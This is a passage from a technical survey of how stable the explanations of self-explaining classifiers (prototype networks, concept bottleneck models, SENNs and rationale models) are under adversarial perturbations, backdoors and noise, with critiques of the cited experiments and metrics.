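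Even so, stable explanations are no substitute for robust predictions. Explanations can also change while predictions hold steady. On a phishing dataset, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that the predictions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, were about as stable as a random forest's or more so, but its SHAP explanations drifted more. Georgiades and colleagues suggest flagging files whose prediction changes while their concepts stay stable. That requires comparing the file with a clean version, which an analyst who receives only the altered file does not have. They also acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the check could manipulate it, and that their altered images may not correspond to firmware that still runs.

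### Attacking one component at a time

In a 2025 report, Pepe and colleagues, three Harvard students, tested which component of a SENN is most vulnerable to attack. They applied FGSM separately to the concept encoder, the relevance network and the aggregator of a network trained on MNIST, using 1,000 images. Attacking the aggregator reduced accuracy the most, and it took a smaller perturbation than the other two attacks needed to do serious damage.

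This comparison puts the aggregator at a disadvantage, because the aggregator takes concepts and scores as input instead of an image. The attack altered those numbers directly, which would require access to the inside of the system. Pepe and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an attacker could get such access if the components ran on separate servers. At very large attack budgets accuracy recovered, apparently because the attack had made both high concept values and high scores low, and low ones high, so the correct class again had the largest total.

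They also report that the SENN kept 97% accuracy at a budget of 25/255 under the most damaging combined attack, while an ordinary network in another paper fell to 30%. But none of their image attacks followed the final label's loss through the whole network, as the firmware attacks did, so the 97% result does not show that a SENN would keep its label under a standard attack.

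## Prototype networks: similarity scores that shift with invisible noise

Unlike PrototypeDL, which Zheng and colleagues attacked, most later prototype networks compare parts of images. They follow ProtoPNet, the bird classifier by Chen and colleagues that matches patches of a photograph to stored patches. Noise can change a match's score and also move the match to a different part of the bird.

### How ProtoPNet turns patches into a class score

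A convolutional network first encodes the photograph as a grid, for example 7 by 7. Each cell holds a vector of 128 or 256 numbers that describes one patch. ProtoPNet also stores ten vectors, called prototypes, for each of 200 species. Late in training, it replaces each prototype with the encoding of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that every prototype has a picture to show the user.

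For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance d to the vector in every cell and converts it to a similarity score:

s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when d is zero. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest score on the grid. A final layer then computes a weighted sum of these 2,000 scores for each species. In the original design, the weights start at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for the others, and later training adjusts them. The explanation shows the prototypes with the highest scores and the patches they matched.

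As in PrototypeDL, the final weights are the same for every input, so only the similarity scores can be unstable. By the same count as for PrototypeDL, the 2,000 scores can vary in at least 1,801 independent directions without affecting any of the 200 class probabilities.

The instability starts in the encoder, an ordinary deep network. Nothing in the design limits how far a patch's vector moves when its pixels change slightly. The encoder can place two patches far apart even when they look identical to a person, or close together when they look nothing alike.

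The logarithm then magnifies small shifts near a prototype. With ε = 0.0001, increasing d from 0.02 to 0.10 lowers the similarity from 3.93 to 2.40, while increasing it from 1.00 to 1.08 lowers the similarity only from 0.69 to 0.66. The closest matches, which the explanation displays, are therefore the most sensitive to these shifts.

Keeping only the highest score also discards its location. Suppose a head prototype scores 3.5 on a bird's head and 1.0 on its belly, and noise swaps these scores. The final layer receives 3.5 in both cases, so this prototype's effect on the prediction is the same. But the explanation now matches a picture of a head to the bird's belly.

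### Matching a head to a stomach

The first demonstration of this on a part-prototype network came from Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. They trained ProtoPNets with three encoders (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19) on CUB-200-2011, the standard collection of bird photographs. They then chose a prototype that matched a sensible place and used PGD to find noise that maximised

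(average similarity at a new location) − (average similarity at the old location)

The noise had an L∞ budget of 8/255, too small for a person to notice, and was added only to the patches that mattered for the two locations. In one example, a head prototype matched the bird's stomach with a higher score than it had matched the head, so a reader could not have spotted the false match by looking for a low score.

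To measure how often the attack works, they took 200 correctly classified test images and, for each one, tried to move each of the five most similar prototypes. They counted the attack as successful on an image if at least one of the five moved. They repeated the test on networks that had undergone adversarial training, which is training on perturbed images with their correct labels.

| Encoder and training | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under a label attack | Success in moving a prototype |
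|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

The success rates probably overstate how often the new explanation would look absurd, because an attack counts as successful if the location changes for just one prototype out of five. The new location can be any other patch, including a neighbouring one on the same part of the bird. Still, the examples with heads and stomachs show that the attack can also produce nonsensical explanations.

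Adversarial training protects the label, but Hoffmann and colleagues point out that it was not obvious that it would also protect the explanation. It cut the success rate of attacks on the explanation by about two thirds or more. This suggests that the label and the explanation are vulnerable for the same reason, which is that the encoder is sensitive to small changes in the pixels. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images by about 20 percentage points.

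### A compression artefact as a hidden cue

In their second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed all the training photographs of those species as JPEG files at 20% quality, which leaves faint artefacts. This could happen by accident, without an attacker, if someone collected the photographs from different sources. They then compared the similarity scores for test images of the compressed species with and without compression.

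To a person, the two versions of a photograph look almost the same. In the example shown for each of the three encoders, the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply once the compression was gone. The drop was not a uniform scaling, because the prototypes with the highest scores on one version were generally not those with the highest scores on the other. Hoffmann and colleagues plot these scores for single images and do not give an average drop for each encoder. They do report accuracy on the whole test set:

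| Encoder | Same species compressed as in training | No images compressed | Implied drop for the compressed species |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | about 71 points |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | about 72 points |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | about 63 points |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. The images of the 100 uncompressed species are identical in both tests, so the whole loss of accuracy must come from the other 100 species, where the loss is about twice the overall figure.

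The networks had evidently learned to tell the species apart by the artefacts, so a drop in similarity correctly indicates that something the network relies on has disappeared. Because the label usually changed as well, this is mostly not instability in Zheng and colleagues' sense. The explanation is faulty in a different way, because it shows the user a matching wing or head without indicating that the match depends on compression.

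Compressing each training image with a probability of 50%, regardless of species, kept the difference in accuracy between compressed and uncompressed images below two points for every encoder. It also made the similarity scores much less erratic, though not completely steady.

### Measuring whether a prototype keeps its body part

Individual examples cannot show which networks are more stable. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) proposed a stability score in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. It uses the 15 kinds of body parts marked in the bird photographs, such as the back, breast, eye and leg.

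For prototype j and image x, they draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the point of highest similarity and record which parts lie inside it. The result, oⱼ(x), is a list of 15 ones and zeros. They add noise ξ to the image and check whether the list stays exactly the same. With M prototypes, and with Iⱼ for the test images of prototype j's species, the score is

S = (1/M) Σⱼ [number of x in Iⱼ for which oⱼ(x) = oⱼ(x + ξ)] / |Iⱼ|

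If a prototype's species has 30 test images and the list stays the same in 18 of them, that prototype contributes 0.6. The noise is either random, drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2, or generated by PGD, which searches for noise that disrupts the prototype's similarity map. Huang and colleagues present the results with random noise as their main results and report that the PGD results agree with them.

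The table gives the random-noise scores as percentages, for five encoders.

| Network | Main difference from ProtoPNet | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | arranges prototypes in a decision tree | 19.8–28.9 | 23.6 |
| ProtoPNet | | 53.8–60.4 | 57.6 |
| ProtoPool | shares prototypes between species | 55.3–62.7 | 59.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | splits prototypes into movable pieces | 53.5–64.7 | 60.1 |
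| TesNet | gives each species its own subspace | 58.2–67.5 | 63.4 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | adds the two modules described below | 63.5–72.1 | 69.2 |

In a typical ProtoPNet, random noise changed the parts in the box more than 40% of the time. Some of these changes are trivial, because several of the marked parts lie close together on a bird and a shift of a few pixels can push one out of the box. Such a change counts the same in the score as a jump from head to tail.

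The score can also overstate stability. If the box contains only background before and after the noise is added, both lists are all zeros and the prototype counts as stable. The score doesn't account for the size of the similarity or for whether the predicted label stays the same, so it measures only one part of explanation stability.

Huang and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of prototypes that land on the same body part in at least 80% of the test images of their species. ProtoPNet's consistency was between 15% and 32%. Most of its prototypes therefore did not land reliably on one body part even without noise, which makes it less surprising that noise could move them.

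### Two modules that raised the score

Their own network starts from a ProtoPNet with a different similarity function, an added loss that keeps a species' prototypes distinct, and new training settings. These changes alone raised the average stability score from 57.6 to 61.9. Two more modules address specific causes of bad matches.

The score aggregation module changes the final layer so that each species' total is a weighted average of only its own prototypes' scores. In ProtoPNet, a prototype normally counts against every other species. A wing prototype for the chipping sparrow therefore has to match that bird's wing while ignoring the almost identical wing of the field sparrow, which shifts it away from representing the wing itself. With the module and a ResNet-34 encoder, the average prototype had 8.5 close counterparts in other species instead of 3.9, which suggests that prototypes of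 related species could now represent the same part. The average stability score rose to 65.4.

The shallow-deep feature alignment module trains the encoder to preserve spatial information. ProtoPNet assumes that each cell of the final grid describes the patch at the same place in the photograph. Early layers roughly preserve this correspondence, but deep layers can lose it. The module computes the cosine similarity between every pair of positions, once for an early layer and once for the last layer, and penalises differences of more than 0.1 between the two similarities. Noise should also be less able to shift a similarity map that lines up better with the photograph. With this module, the average stability score rose again, to 69.2.

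Accuracy also rose, averaging 84.7% across the five encoders compared with ProtoPNet's 79.1%, whereas adversarial training had reduced the accuracy of Hoffmann and colleagues' networks by a quarter. But the two results are hard to compare directly, because the modules' gain of about 7 points was mainly against random noise, while adversarial training was tested against a deliberate search.

### Training prototypes to agree on two views

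PIP-Net, a prototype network from 2023, makes stability a training goal. Each cell of its grid holds one number per prototype, and the network stores no prototype vectors. A softmax turns the numbers in each cell into positive shares that sum to 1, so one prototype's share of a patch can rise only if others fall. The network keeps each prototype's highest share on the grid and adds these up using nonnegative weights.

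During training, PIP-Net receives two altered views of each image, with changes to properties such as colour and brightness. Its alignment loss is

L = −Σᵢ log(z′ᵢ · z″ᵢ)

where z′ᵢ and z″ᵢ are the shares for the same patch i in the two views. If both views give the shares (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the dot product is 0.815 and the patch adds 0.20 to the loss. If the second view gives (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), the product is 0.0925 and the patch adds 2.38. Training thus penalises a prototype assignment that changes when the picture's appearance does. The SENN gradient penalty has no such effect on the concepts.

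Assigning every patch to the same prototype would also minimise this loss, just as a constant explanation gets a perfect Lipschitz estimate. PIP-Net therefore includes another loss term that pushes every prototype to appear at least once in each batch of images.

A benchmark by Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, supports the idea. They compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four image collections. They made seven mild changes to each test image at once, raising brightness, contrast and saturation by 12.5% each, shifting the hue, adding 5% noise, compressing it at 90% quality and blurring it slightly. They then measured how far the five most active prototypes moved and how much their scores changed.

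PIP-Net was the steadiest in both respects and the most accurate on the birds, at 74.0% against 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool. Schlinge and colleagues trained all three networks on images with altered colours and brightness, so that training alone does not explain PIP-Net's advantage. Grid size does not explain it either, because all three used a 7 by 7 grid in this comparison, although PIP-Net normally uses a finer 28 by 28 grid.

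The ranking of PIP-Net's prototypes was less stable than their scores. The softmax keeps every score between 0 and 1, and the top five are often nearly equal, so a tiny change can swap their ranks. In ProtoPool, the point of highest similarity often moved even when the overall similarity map changed little. Because ProtoPool keeps only the maximum, the match it displays is less stable than the map.

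Newer prototype networks are still not fully stable under noise. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) list stability scores under Huang and colleagues' random-noise protocol of 89.7% for PIP-Net, 75.9% for their own OPAL, 66.3% for LucidPPN and 56.7% for ProtoPNet. They took many of the rival scores from earlier papers, so differences between encoders may explain some of the spread.

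Like PIP-Net, OPAL makes prototypes compete for each patch through a softmax, but it does not train on pairs of views. When Carretero and colleagues removed the softmax and the step that keeps each prototype's highest value, OPAL's stability score fell from 75.9% to 65.1%, while accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. Competition between prototypes seems to improve stability even without PIP-Net's alignment loss. Carretero and colleagues suggest that PIP-Net's remaining lead may come from its special pre-training and additional losses. This fits the benchmark, but no experiment in either paper isolates the effect of the two views.

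PIP-Net's score may also benefit from the stability score's leniency towards background, since its prototypes covered more background than ProtoPNet's on the bird photographs in the 2025 benchmark. Both comparisons used random or mild changes, some of them much like the alterations in PIP-Net's training, so they don't show how well PIP-Net would withstand the PGD search that shifted ProtoPNet's matches from heads to stomachs.

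Prototypes can also be highly stable without showing what distinguishes the classes. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) tested several networks on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds whose distinguishing parts are known. PIP-Net's prototypes landed very consistently on the same parts, but the network scored zero on target sensitivity, which measures whether an explanation picks out the parts that separate one class from another. This may be because PIP-Net first learns its prototypes without class labels, which favours features that are easy to recognise again, whether or not they distinguish the classes.

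Turbé and colleagues' network, ProtoFM, keeps a large pre-trained image model unchanged and trains about a million parameters on top of it. It also requires two altered views of an image to activate the same prototypes. Its prototypes landed on the same parts less consistently than PIP-Net's, but its stability score on FunnyBirds was 0.99. Its average over the FunnyBirds tests of explanation quality was 0.92, the highest of any prototype network in the comparison. FunnyBirds is a single artificial dataset, but these results suggest that stable prototypes can still be informative. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) also tests PixPNet, another prototype network, but it mainly studies concept bottleneck models, so its results belong with the discussion of those models.

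In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) alter the network or its training. In one experiment, they replaced the prototypes of a bird classifier, ProtoViT, with patches from photographs of cars and then adjusted its final layer. The best altered version still classified 85.7% of birds correctly, compared with 87.2% for the normal network. In another experiment, they retrained a PIP-Net that diagnoses skin lesions so that a small pattern in a corner of the image reversed the diagnosis, and they used PIP-Net's own alignment loss to keep the explanation close to the original. With one encoder, the pattern changed 91.0% of predictions, while accuracy on ordinary images dropped by only 0.1 points. These experiments show that a prototype's picture is weak evidence of what the network's internal features mean, and that someone who controls the training can hide the real reason for a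 prediction. They do not show that explanations are unstable in a network trained without tampering, and Baniecki and Biecek call their attacks incomparable with adversarial examples. The skin-lesion attack changes the label and keeps the explanation nearly the same, which is the reverse of an explanation attack, so a test that looks only for changes in the explanation would miss it.

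## Concept bottleneck models: named concepts under perturbation

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) explains a prediction with named concepts, such as a black wing or a bone spur, instead of a prototype's picture. Its concept encoder, h(x), computes the concept values, and its label predictor computes the label from those values alone. In the bird experiments below, the label predictor is a single linear layer, Wh(x) + b. Its weights act as relevance scores and, as in PrototypeDL, are the same for every image, so any instability must come from the concept values.

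CBMs differ from SENNs mainly in their training. Each image used to train a CBM is labelled with the correct value of every concept, and the loss penalises the encoder for getting them wrong. Joint training fits the encoder and the label predictor together, while sequential training fits the encoder first, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, argue that this supervision makes a CBM more trustworthy than a SENN, whose users have to work out what each concept stands for. Named concepts also make a bad explanation easier to catch. A radiologist can check the x-ray if "bone spur" rises from 0.1 to 0.8, but few readers could say whether the same rise in a SENN's third concept is wrong.

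### What the labels fix

The labels constrain the concept values only at the training images. If a training photograph shows a black wing, the loss penalizes values far from 1 for that concept on that photograph, but it doesn't limit how far the value can fall when every pixel changes slightly.

A SENN can shrink its concepts and enlarge its relevance scores without changing any prediction. Concept labels prevent this in a CBM, because a concept that is present has to score near 1. The labels also make the concepts more uniform within a class. In the CUB-200-2011 bird photographs, for example, all images of a species carry the same 112 concept labels.

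How far the concepts can move without affecting the prediction depends on the task. A network that grades knee x-rays computes one number from ten concepts, which leaves nine independent directions in which small changes do not affect the grade. For a network that identifies 200 bird species from 112 concepts, there may be no direction that leaves every probability unchanged. As with a SENN, however, an attack only has to keep the top prediction the same.

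A correct concept value may also come from the wrong part of the image. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) masks the parts of a bird that several concepts refer to. The scores of several of those concepts rise instead of falling, and two of the four concepts shown become wrong, while the predicted species stays correct. The paper attributes such failures partly to encoders that compute every local concept from one summary of the whole image, so a change to the background can affect the score for "black wing".

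Baniecki and Biecek are more optimistic. They argue that CBMs resist the kind of tampering that put pictures of cars into a bird classifier, because training ties each concept to its label, and that hidden triggers would be easier to discover when the concepts have names. Their argument applies to attackers who alter the network, but not to those who alter only the image.

### Erasing and inventing concepts

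Sinha and colleagues tested that case with three attacks meant to keep the predicted label unchanged. Erasure lowers the value of a present concept below 0.5, introduction raises the values of absent concepts above 0.5, and confounding does both at once. Each attack takes small gradient steps on a weighted sum of two terms, one for the targeted concepts and one for the label.

The experiments used three datasets. The bird dataset has 112 concepts. The knee x-ray dataset has ten medical concepts with continuous values, so "erasure" here means changing a value by more than 2, and introduction does not apply. ConceptMNIST has 12 concepts for each handwritten digit. Ten indicate which digit it is, and two indicate whether it has curved and straight lines. The attacks targeted 500 random test images from each dataset, leaving out any with a wrong label or very inaccurate concepts.

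The table shows how often erasure succeeded, how many false concepts the introduction attack added (as a percentage of the original number), and how similar the sets of concepts were before and after confounding. Similarity is measured by the Jaccard index, the number of concepts the two sets share divided by the number of distinct concepts across both. Hybrid training fits only the encoder for the first half and both stages for the second. The last two rows add a defence, described below.

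| Training | Erased: digits / birds / knees | Introduced: digits / birds | Similarity after confounding: digits / birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% / 66% / 62% | 114% / 33% | 0.38 / 0.20 |
| Sequential | 44% / 56% / 54% | 71% / 30% | 0.44 / 0.23 |
| Hybrid | 51% / 59% / 54% | 102% / 31% | 0.41 / 0.25 |
| Joint, defended | 22% / 32% / 5% | 18% / 13% | 0.52 / 0.49 |
| Hybrid, defended | 18% / 23% / 1% | 13% / 23% | 0.55 / 0.54 |

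The concepts were unstable even though they had clear names. A digit has only two or three true concepts, so an introduction rate of 114% means that the attack added two or three false ones. Erasure can leave an image labeled 4 with the concept "is a 4" marked absent. The erasure attack computes a separate perturbation for each concept, so a rate of 66% does not mean that two thirds of a bird's concepts vanish together. The confounding results are a better guide to how much of an explanation one perturbation can change. On the birds, with joint training, only a fifth of the concepts present before or after the attack were present both times.

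The concepts were much steadier when the search did not target them. Without the concept term, the attack erased at most 4% of concepts on any dataset. This fits the firmware results, where attacks on the label left a SENN's concepts largely unchanged.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts more fragile than sequential training does, and suggest that joint training ties the concepts to the label through chance correlations. The erasure and introduction results are consistent with this conclusion. But on the knee x-rays, confounding changed the sequential network's concepts by 1.06 on average and the joint network's by only 0.57, so sequential training does not always make concepts more stable.

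The size of the perturbations is uncertain because Sinha and colleagues give L∞ budgets of 30 for the digits, 0.2 for the birds and 10 for the knees without stating units. Their images have pixel values from 0 to 1, so 30 and 10 must refer to another scale, presumably 0 to 255. If 0.2 is also on that scale, the attack on the birds changed each pixel by less than a thousandth of the brightness range, and the result is very strong. If 0.2 is on the 0-to-1 scale, the change could be a fifth of the range and easily visible.

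The search settings favour the smaller reading of the budget. An erasure attack takes at most 1,000 steps of 0.0001, so it can change a pixel by at most 0.1. Raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the success rate on the birds from 65% to 99%. It could not have had this effect on the 0-to-1 scale, where both budgets would exceed the 0.1 limit.

The same kind of attack applies to zero-shot classifiers, which recognise classes absent from their training data by matching predicted concepts to descriptions. *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) presents an attack that increases the error in the predicted concepts without changing the predicted class, because a drop in class accuracy might trigger a security warning.

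### What training against the attack recovered

The defence, Robust Concept Learning, applies adversarial training to the concept predictions. For each training image, an inner loop searches for a small perturbation that makes the predicted concepts as wrong as possible. The outer loop then trains the network to predict the correct concepts for both the original and perturbed images, and the correct label for the original.

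It cut the erasure rate by at least half on every dataset. How well it works against introduction is less clear, because the paper gives two figures for the hybrid network on the birds, 23% in the main results and 7% in the appendix.

The defence also made the bird network less accurate. With hybrid training, label errors rose from 21% to 28% and concept errors from 11% to 18%. The network predicts 112 concepts, so it got about 20 wrong per unperturbed image instead of 12. A sequential network without the defence had a concept error of 7%, or about eight wrong concepts. Someone who expects camera noise but no attacker might reasonably prefer the sequential network, whose explanations are easier to attack but more often correct. On the knee data, the defence slightly reduced the concept error, from 0.58 to 0.53, but raised the grade error from 0.40 to 0.45.

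In the knee results, the average change in the jointly trained network's concepts under confounding fell from 0.57 to 0.0058, and the success rate of erasure against the hybrid network stayed at 1% even with double the budget. The steep fall could mean that the concepts had become very stable, or only that the gradients had become too small for the attack's search to use. An attack that does not use gradients would distinguish the two, but Sinha and colleagues do not report one.

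### Why another study found bottlenecks robust

Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*. They compared CBMs with ordinary networks that had the same layers but learned only from the labels. They attacked the predicted label with PGD and measured how often it remained correct.

On ConceptMNIST, the sequential CBM was 3.67 points more accurate than the ordinary network once the attack budget exceeded 0.1. On the birds, the ordinary network was more accurate without an attack and at budgets of 0.0005 to 0.001. The sequential CBM was more accurate at larger budgets, by 10.7 points at 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even 0.005 is little more than one of 255 brightness steps, so the bird results cover only weak attacks.

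The advantage also disappeared with adversarial training. The ordinary network then beat the CBMs by about 9% on the bird images and was more robust at perturbation budgets it had not trained on. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that a fixed set of concepts gives a CBM less room to adapt. Adding concepts to ConceptMNIST sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the joint network's accuracy under attack.

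These findings are compatible with those of Sinha and colleagues because Rasheed and colleagues measured labels, while Sinha and colleagues measured concepts. Rasheed and colleagues' theory shows how concepts can change without changing the label. They define vulnerability as the size of the output's gradient with respect to the input. By the chain rule, this gradient combines the label predictor's weights with the encoder's slopes. Suppose two concepts both have a weight of 1 for a class, and a change in the image raises the first at a rate of 10 and lowers the second at the same rate. The class's score does not change, so this direction adds nothing to the vulnerability, even though both concepts are changing quickly.

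Rasheed and colleagues argue that a bottleneck must reduce the vulnerability because it filters out irrelevant variation. The chain rule alone does not establish this, because it applies equally to the ordinary network, which has the same layers, and does not require the CBM's slopes to be smaller.

A robust label may even help an attacker change the explanation. Sinha and colleagues' attacks must leave the label unchanged, so the further the concepts can move before the label changes, the more of the explanation an attacker can rewrite. Neither study tests this. A test would measure, on the same networks, how well the label withstands a label attack and how far the concepts move under a concept attack.

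### Perturbing an image through its generator

*Interpretable but Fragile?* tries to reconcile the two studies. It argues that they used different notions of robustness and different perturbations, and it compares two kinds of perturbation in the same set-up. Both pass through an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers (the latent code) into a picture. The generator has its own concept layer, in which each concept is either present or absent.

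One kind of perturbation adds noise with L₂ norm at most ε to the latent code. The other flips τ randomly chosen concepts inside the generator, which then produces an image of the altered bird. In both cases the classifiers receive a new image. The flips do not directly change the CBM's own concept values, although the term "concept flip" may suggest that they do.

Three measures describe the outcome. The concept flip rate is the average number of the generator's concepts that change. The prediction flip rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes. Decision function sensitivity is the average distance that the CBM's own concept values move, so it is the only one that measures change in the CBM's explanation.

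The study compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a post-hoc CBM, made by adding a concept layer to the same ResNet-50 after training. It kept only generated images on which the two models agreed. The table shows results for the bird data, with 15 concepts, at six of the nine budgets.

| Perturbation | Concept flip rate | Labels changed, ordinary network | Labels changed, CBM | Movement of the CBM's concepts |
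|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, ε = 0.05 | 0.40 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 1.28 |
| Latent noise, ε = 0.3 | 2.14 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 3.26 |
| Latent noise, ε = 0.8 | 4.10 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 4.84 |
| 1 concept flipped | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% | 1.87 |
| 5 concepts flipped | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% | 3.61 |
| 10 concepts flipped | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 4.46 |

On the bird images, the CBM's label changed more often than the ordinary network's at all nine budgets, but only the difference at five flipped concepts remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The consistent direction suggests a small disadvantage for the CBM. However, the nine comparisons are not independent, and the five groups of 200 images used for each could overlap.

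High flip rates do not necessarily indicate a fault in either network. If the generator redraws a bird with different wings and a different beak, the new image may show another species. The explanation should also change when the bird changes.

The other dataset, RIVAL-10, has ten easily distinguished classes and 18 concepts. Flipping one concept changed no labels in either network, but the CBM's concept values moved by 1.84, about as far as on the birds. With five flips, 0.7% of the labels changed and the concept values moved by 3.14. The explanations therefore changed while almost all labels stayed the same. This is weaker evidence of instability than Sinha and colleagues' attacks, because the image itself had again changed. The paper calls the CBM's concept representation comparatively stable, but it gives no baseline for judging these movements, such as the distance between two unrelated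 images.

The models ranked differently under adversarial attack than under random noise. An attack on the birds' latent codes using APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, left the ordinary network with 8% accuracy and the CBM with 23.5% at a budget of 0.03. When the attack targeted the generator's concepts instead, the CBM did worse, with 41% accuracy against the ordinary network's 44%. At a budget of 0.01, the gap widened to 60.5% against 72%.

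Whether the bottleneck makes labels more or less stable also depends on the underlying network. On a version of RIVAL-10 with ten added classes similar to the original ones, latent noise of 0.5 changed 9.9% of the ordinary ResNet-50's labels and 7.4% of its CBM's. With DenseNet-161, the same noise changed 9.1% of the ordinary network's labels and 12.2% of the CBM's.

The paper also computes certificates, which guarantee that no perturbation within some distance can change the label. It uses randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If the top class wins with probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the label is safe from any change to the latent code smaller than

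R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.128.

On the bird dataset at σ = 0.1, the average certified radius was 0.103 for the ordinary network and 0.092 for the CBM. On RIVAL-10, both reached 0.246. A similar certificate for concept flips covered about three flips on RIVAL-10 at the highest noise level, but an average of less than 0.01 flips on the bird dataset, so hardly any bird image had a guarantee against even one flip. All of these certificates protect the smoothed classifier's label, and certifying an explanation requires a different guarantee.

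The study ran the same tests on the prototype network PixPNet, using the bird images. Its predicted label changed more often than the ordinary network's in all four settings, for example 28.7% against 24.0% under the weaker latent noise. The study did not measure whether PixPNet's prototypes matched different places, so this result covers only its predictions.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* correctly states that the two earlier studies measured different things, but its experiments do not test that explanation directly. They use generated images and post-hoc CBMs, whereas the earlier studies altered real images and trained their encoders on the concept labels. The paper also does not search for perturbations that change a CBM's predicted concepts without changing its predicted label.

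### Changes made inside the bottleneck

Some tests alter the concept values directly instead of changing the image. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) adds noise to up to half of the concepts at test time. A classifier that uses a weighted sum of the concepts lost more accuracy than one that compares the whole list of concepts with a typical list for each class, probably because one noisy concept with a large weight can dominate the sum. Sinha and Zhang also describe concept-level backdoors, in which an attacker plants a combination of concept values that triggers a chosen label. Such tests show how the label predictor responds to wrong concepts, but not how easily a change to the image would produce them.

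Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculates the smallest change to the concept values that alters the label. For a linear label predictor, this is the distance to the boundary between two classes:

(lead of the true class) / ‖w_t − w_y‖

where w_y and w_t are the weights for the true class and the wrong one. In the earlier example with two concepts, class A led by 0.1 and the scores for the two classes differed by (1, −0.9), a vector of length 1.35. A change of just over 0.074 in the concepts is therefore enough to make B win. This attack has the opposite aim to Sinha and colleagues', since it changes the label and alters the explanation as little as possible.

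On 15 bird species with 312 concepts, the average change needed was 0.46. To increase it, Sridhar proposes SPECTRA, a training term that rewards a larger distance to the boundary. According to the abstract, SPECTRA raised the distance to over 4,200 and kept accuracy within 2.2% of the original, but these figures come from different settings. The setting that lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 70.2% gave a distance of 14.3, and the one that gave a distance of 4,250 had an accuracy of 61.6%.

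The larger figure cannot be the smallest change that alters the label. Each concept value lies between 0 and 1, so the distance between two lists of 312 values is at most √312, or about 17.7. If the network assigns two images to different species, moving the first image's concepts in a straight line towards the second's must change the label at some point. The smallest change for either image is therefore at most 17.7. The error may come from one of the paper's two formulas, which requires the chosen wrong class to outscore every other class by an exact amount and so generally gives a larger change than necessary.

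Sridhar relates these distances to pixel changes through a Lipschitz bound. If the encoder magnifies changes by at most a factor of L, altering the concepts by 0.46 requires changing the image by at least 0.46/L. The paper does not measure L, but if L were 100, that minimum would be only 0.0046. SPECTRA's extra term does not reduce L, because it uses the annotated concept values and adjusts only the label predictor. It makes the label less sensitive to the concepts but leaves the encoder as easy to manipulate as before, which could give an attacker more room to change the explanation without changing the label.

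## Models that select the words or graph parts they use

In SENN terms, a rationale model treats the words of a text as its concepts and gives each one a relevance score of 0 or 1. Some graph networks select edges instead, such as the bonds of a molecule.

A rationale model's selector reads the whole text, scores each word and converts the scores into a mask of ones and zeros. Its predictor receives only the words marked with a one, so the selection seems a natural explanation. In most cases the training data doesn't mark which words are right to select. Training rewards correct labels and limits how many words the selector may keep.

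### Why a selection can jump

Some selectors keep every word whose score passes a threshold, and others keep the k words with the highest scores. Either rule can turn a tiny change in a score into a different explanation. Suppose a selector with k = 2 reads a film review before and after a small edit, and these are its four highest-scoring words:

| Word | Score before | Score after | Selected before | Selected after |
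|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 0.90 | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| superb | 0.62 | 0.61 | yes | no |
| slow | 0.61 | 0.62 | no | yes |
| ending | 0.30 | 0.30 | no | no |

No score changed by more than 0.01, but "slow", a criticism, replaced "superb" as one of the two selected words. The label can easily stay the same. If the predictor adds 3 for "brilliant" and 2 for "superb" and subtracts 1 for "slow", the total falls from 5 to 2, which is still positive.

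The list of scores moved by about 0.014 and the mask by about 1.41, 100 times as far. If the scores for "superb" and "slow" had started only 0.001 apart, swapping them would have changed the scores a tenth as much but moved the mask just as far. The ratio has no upper limit, so smoothing the scores cannot remove the jump. The selection is stable only when there is a gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one. If that gap is g, the selection stays the same as long as every score moves by less than g/2. Here g is 0.01, so only movements below 0.005 are guaranteed to leave the selection unchanged.

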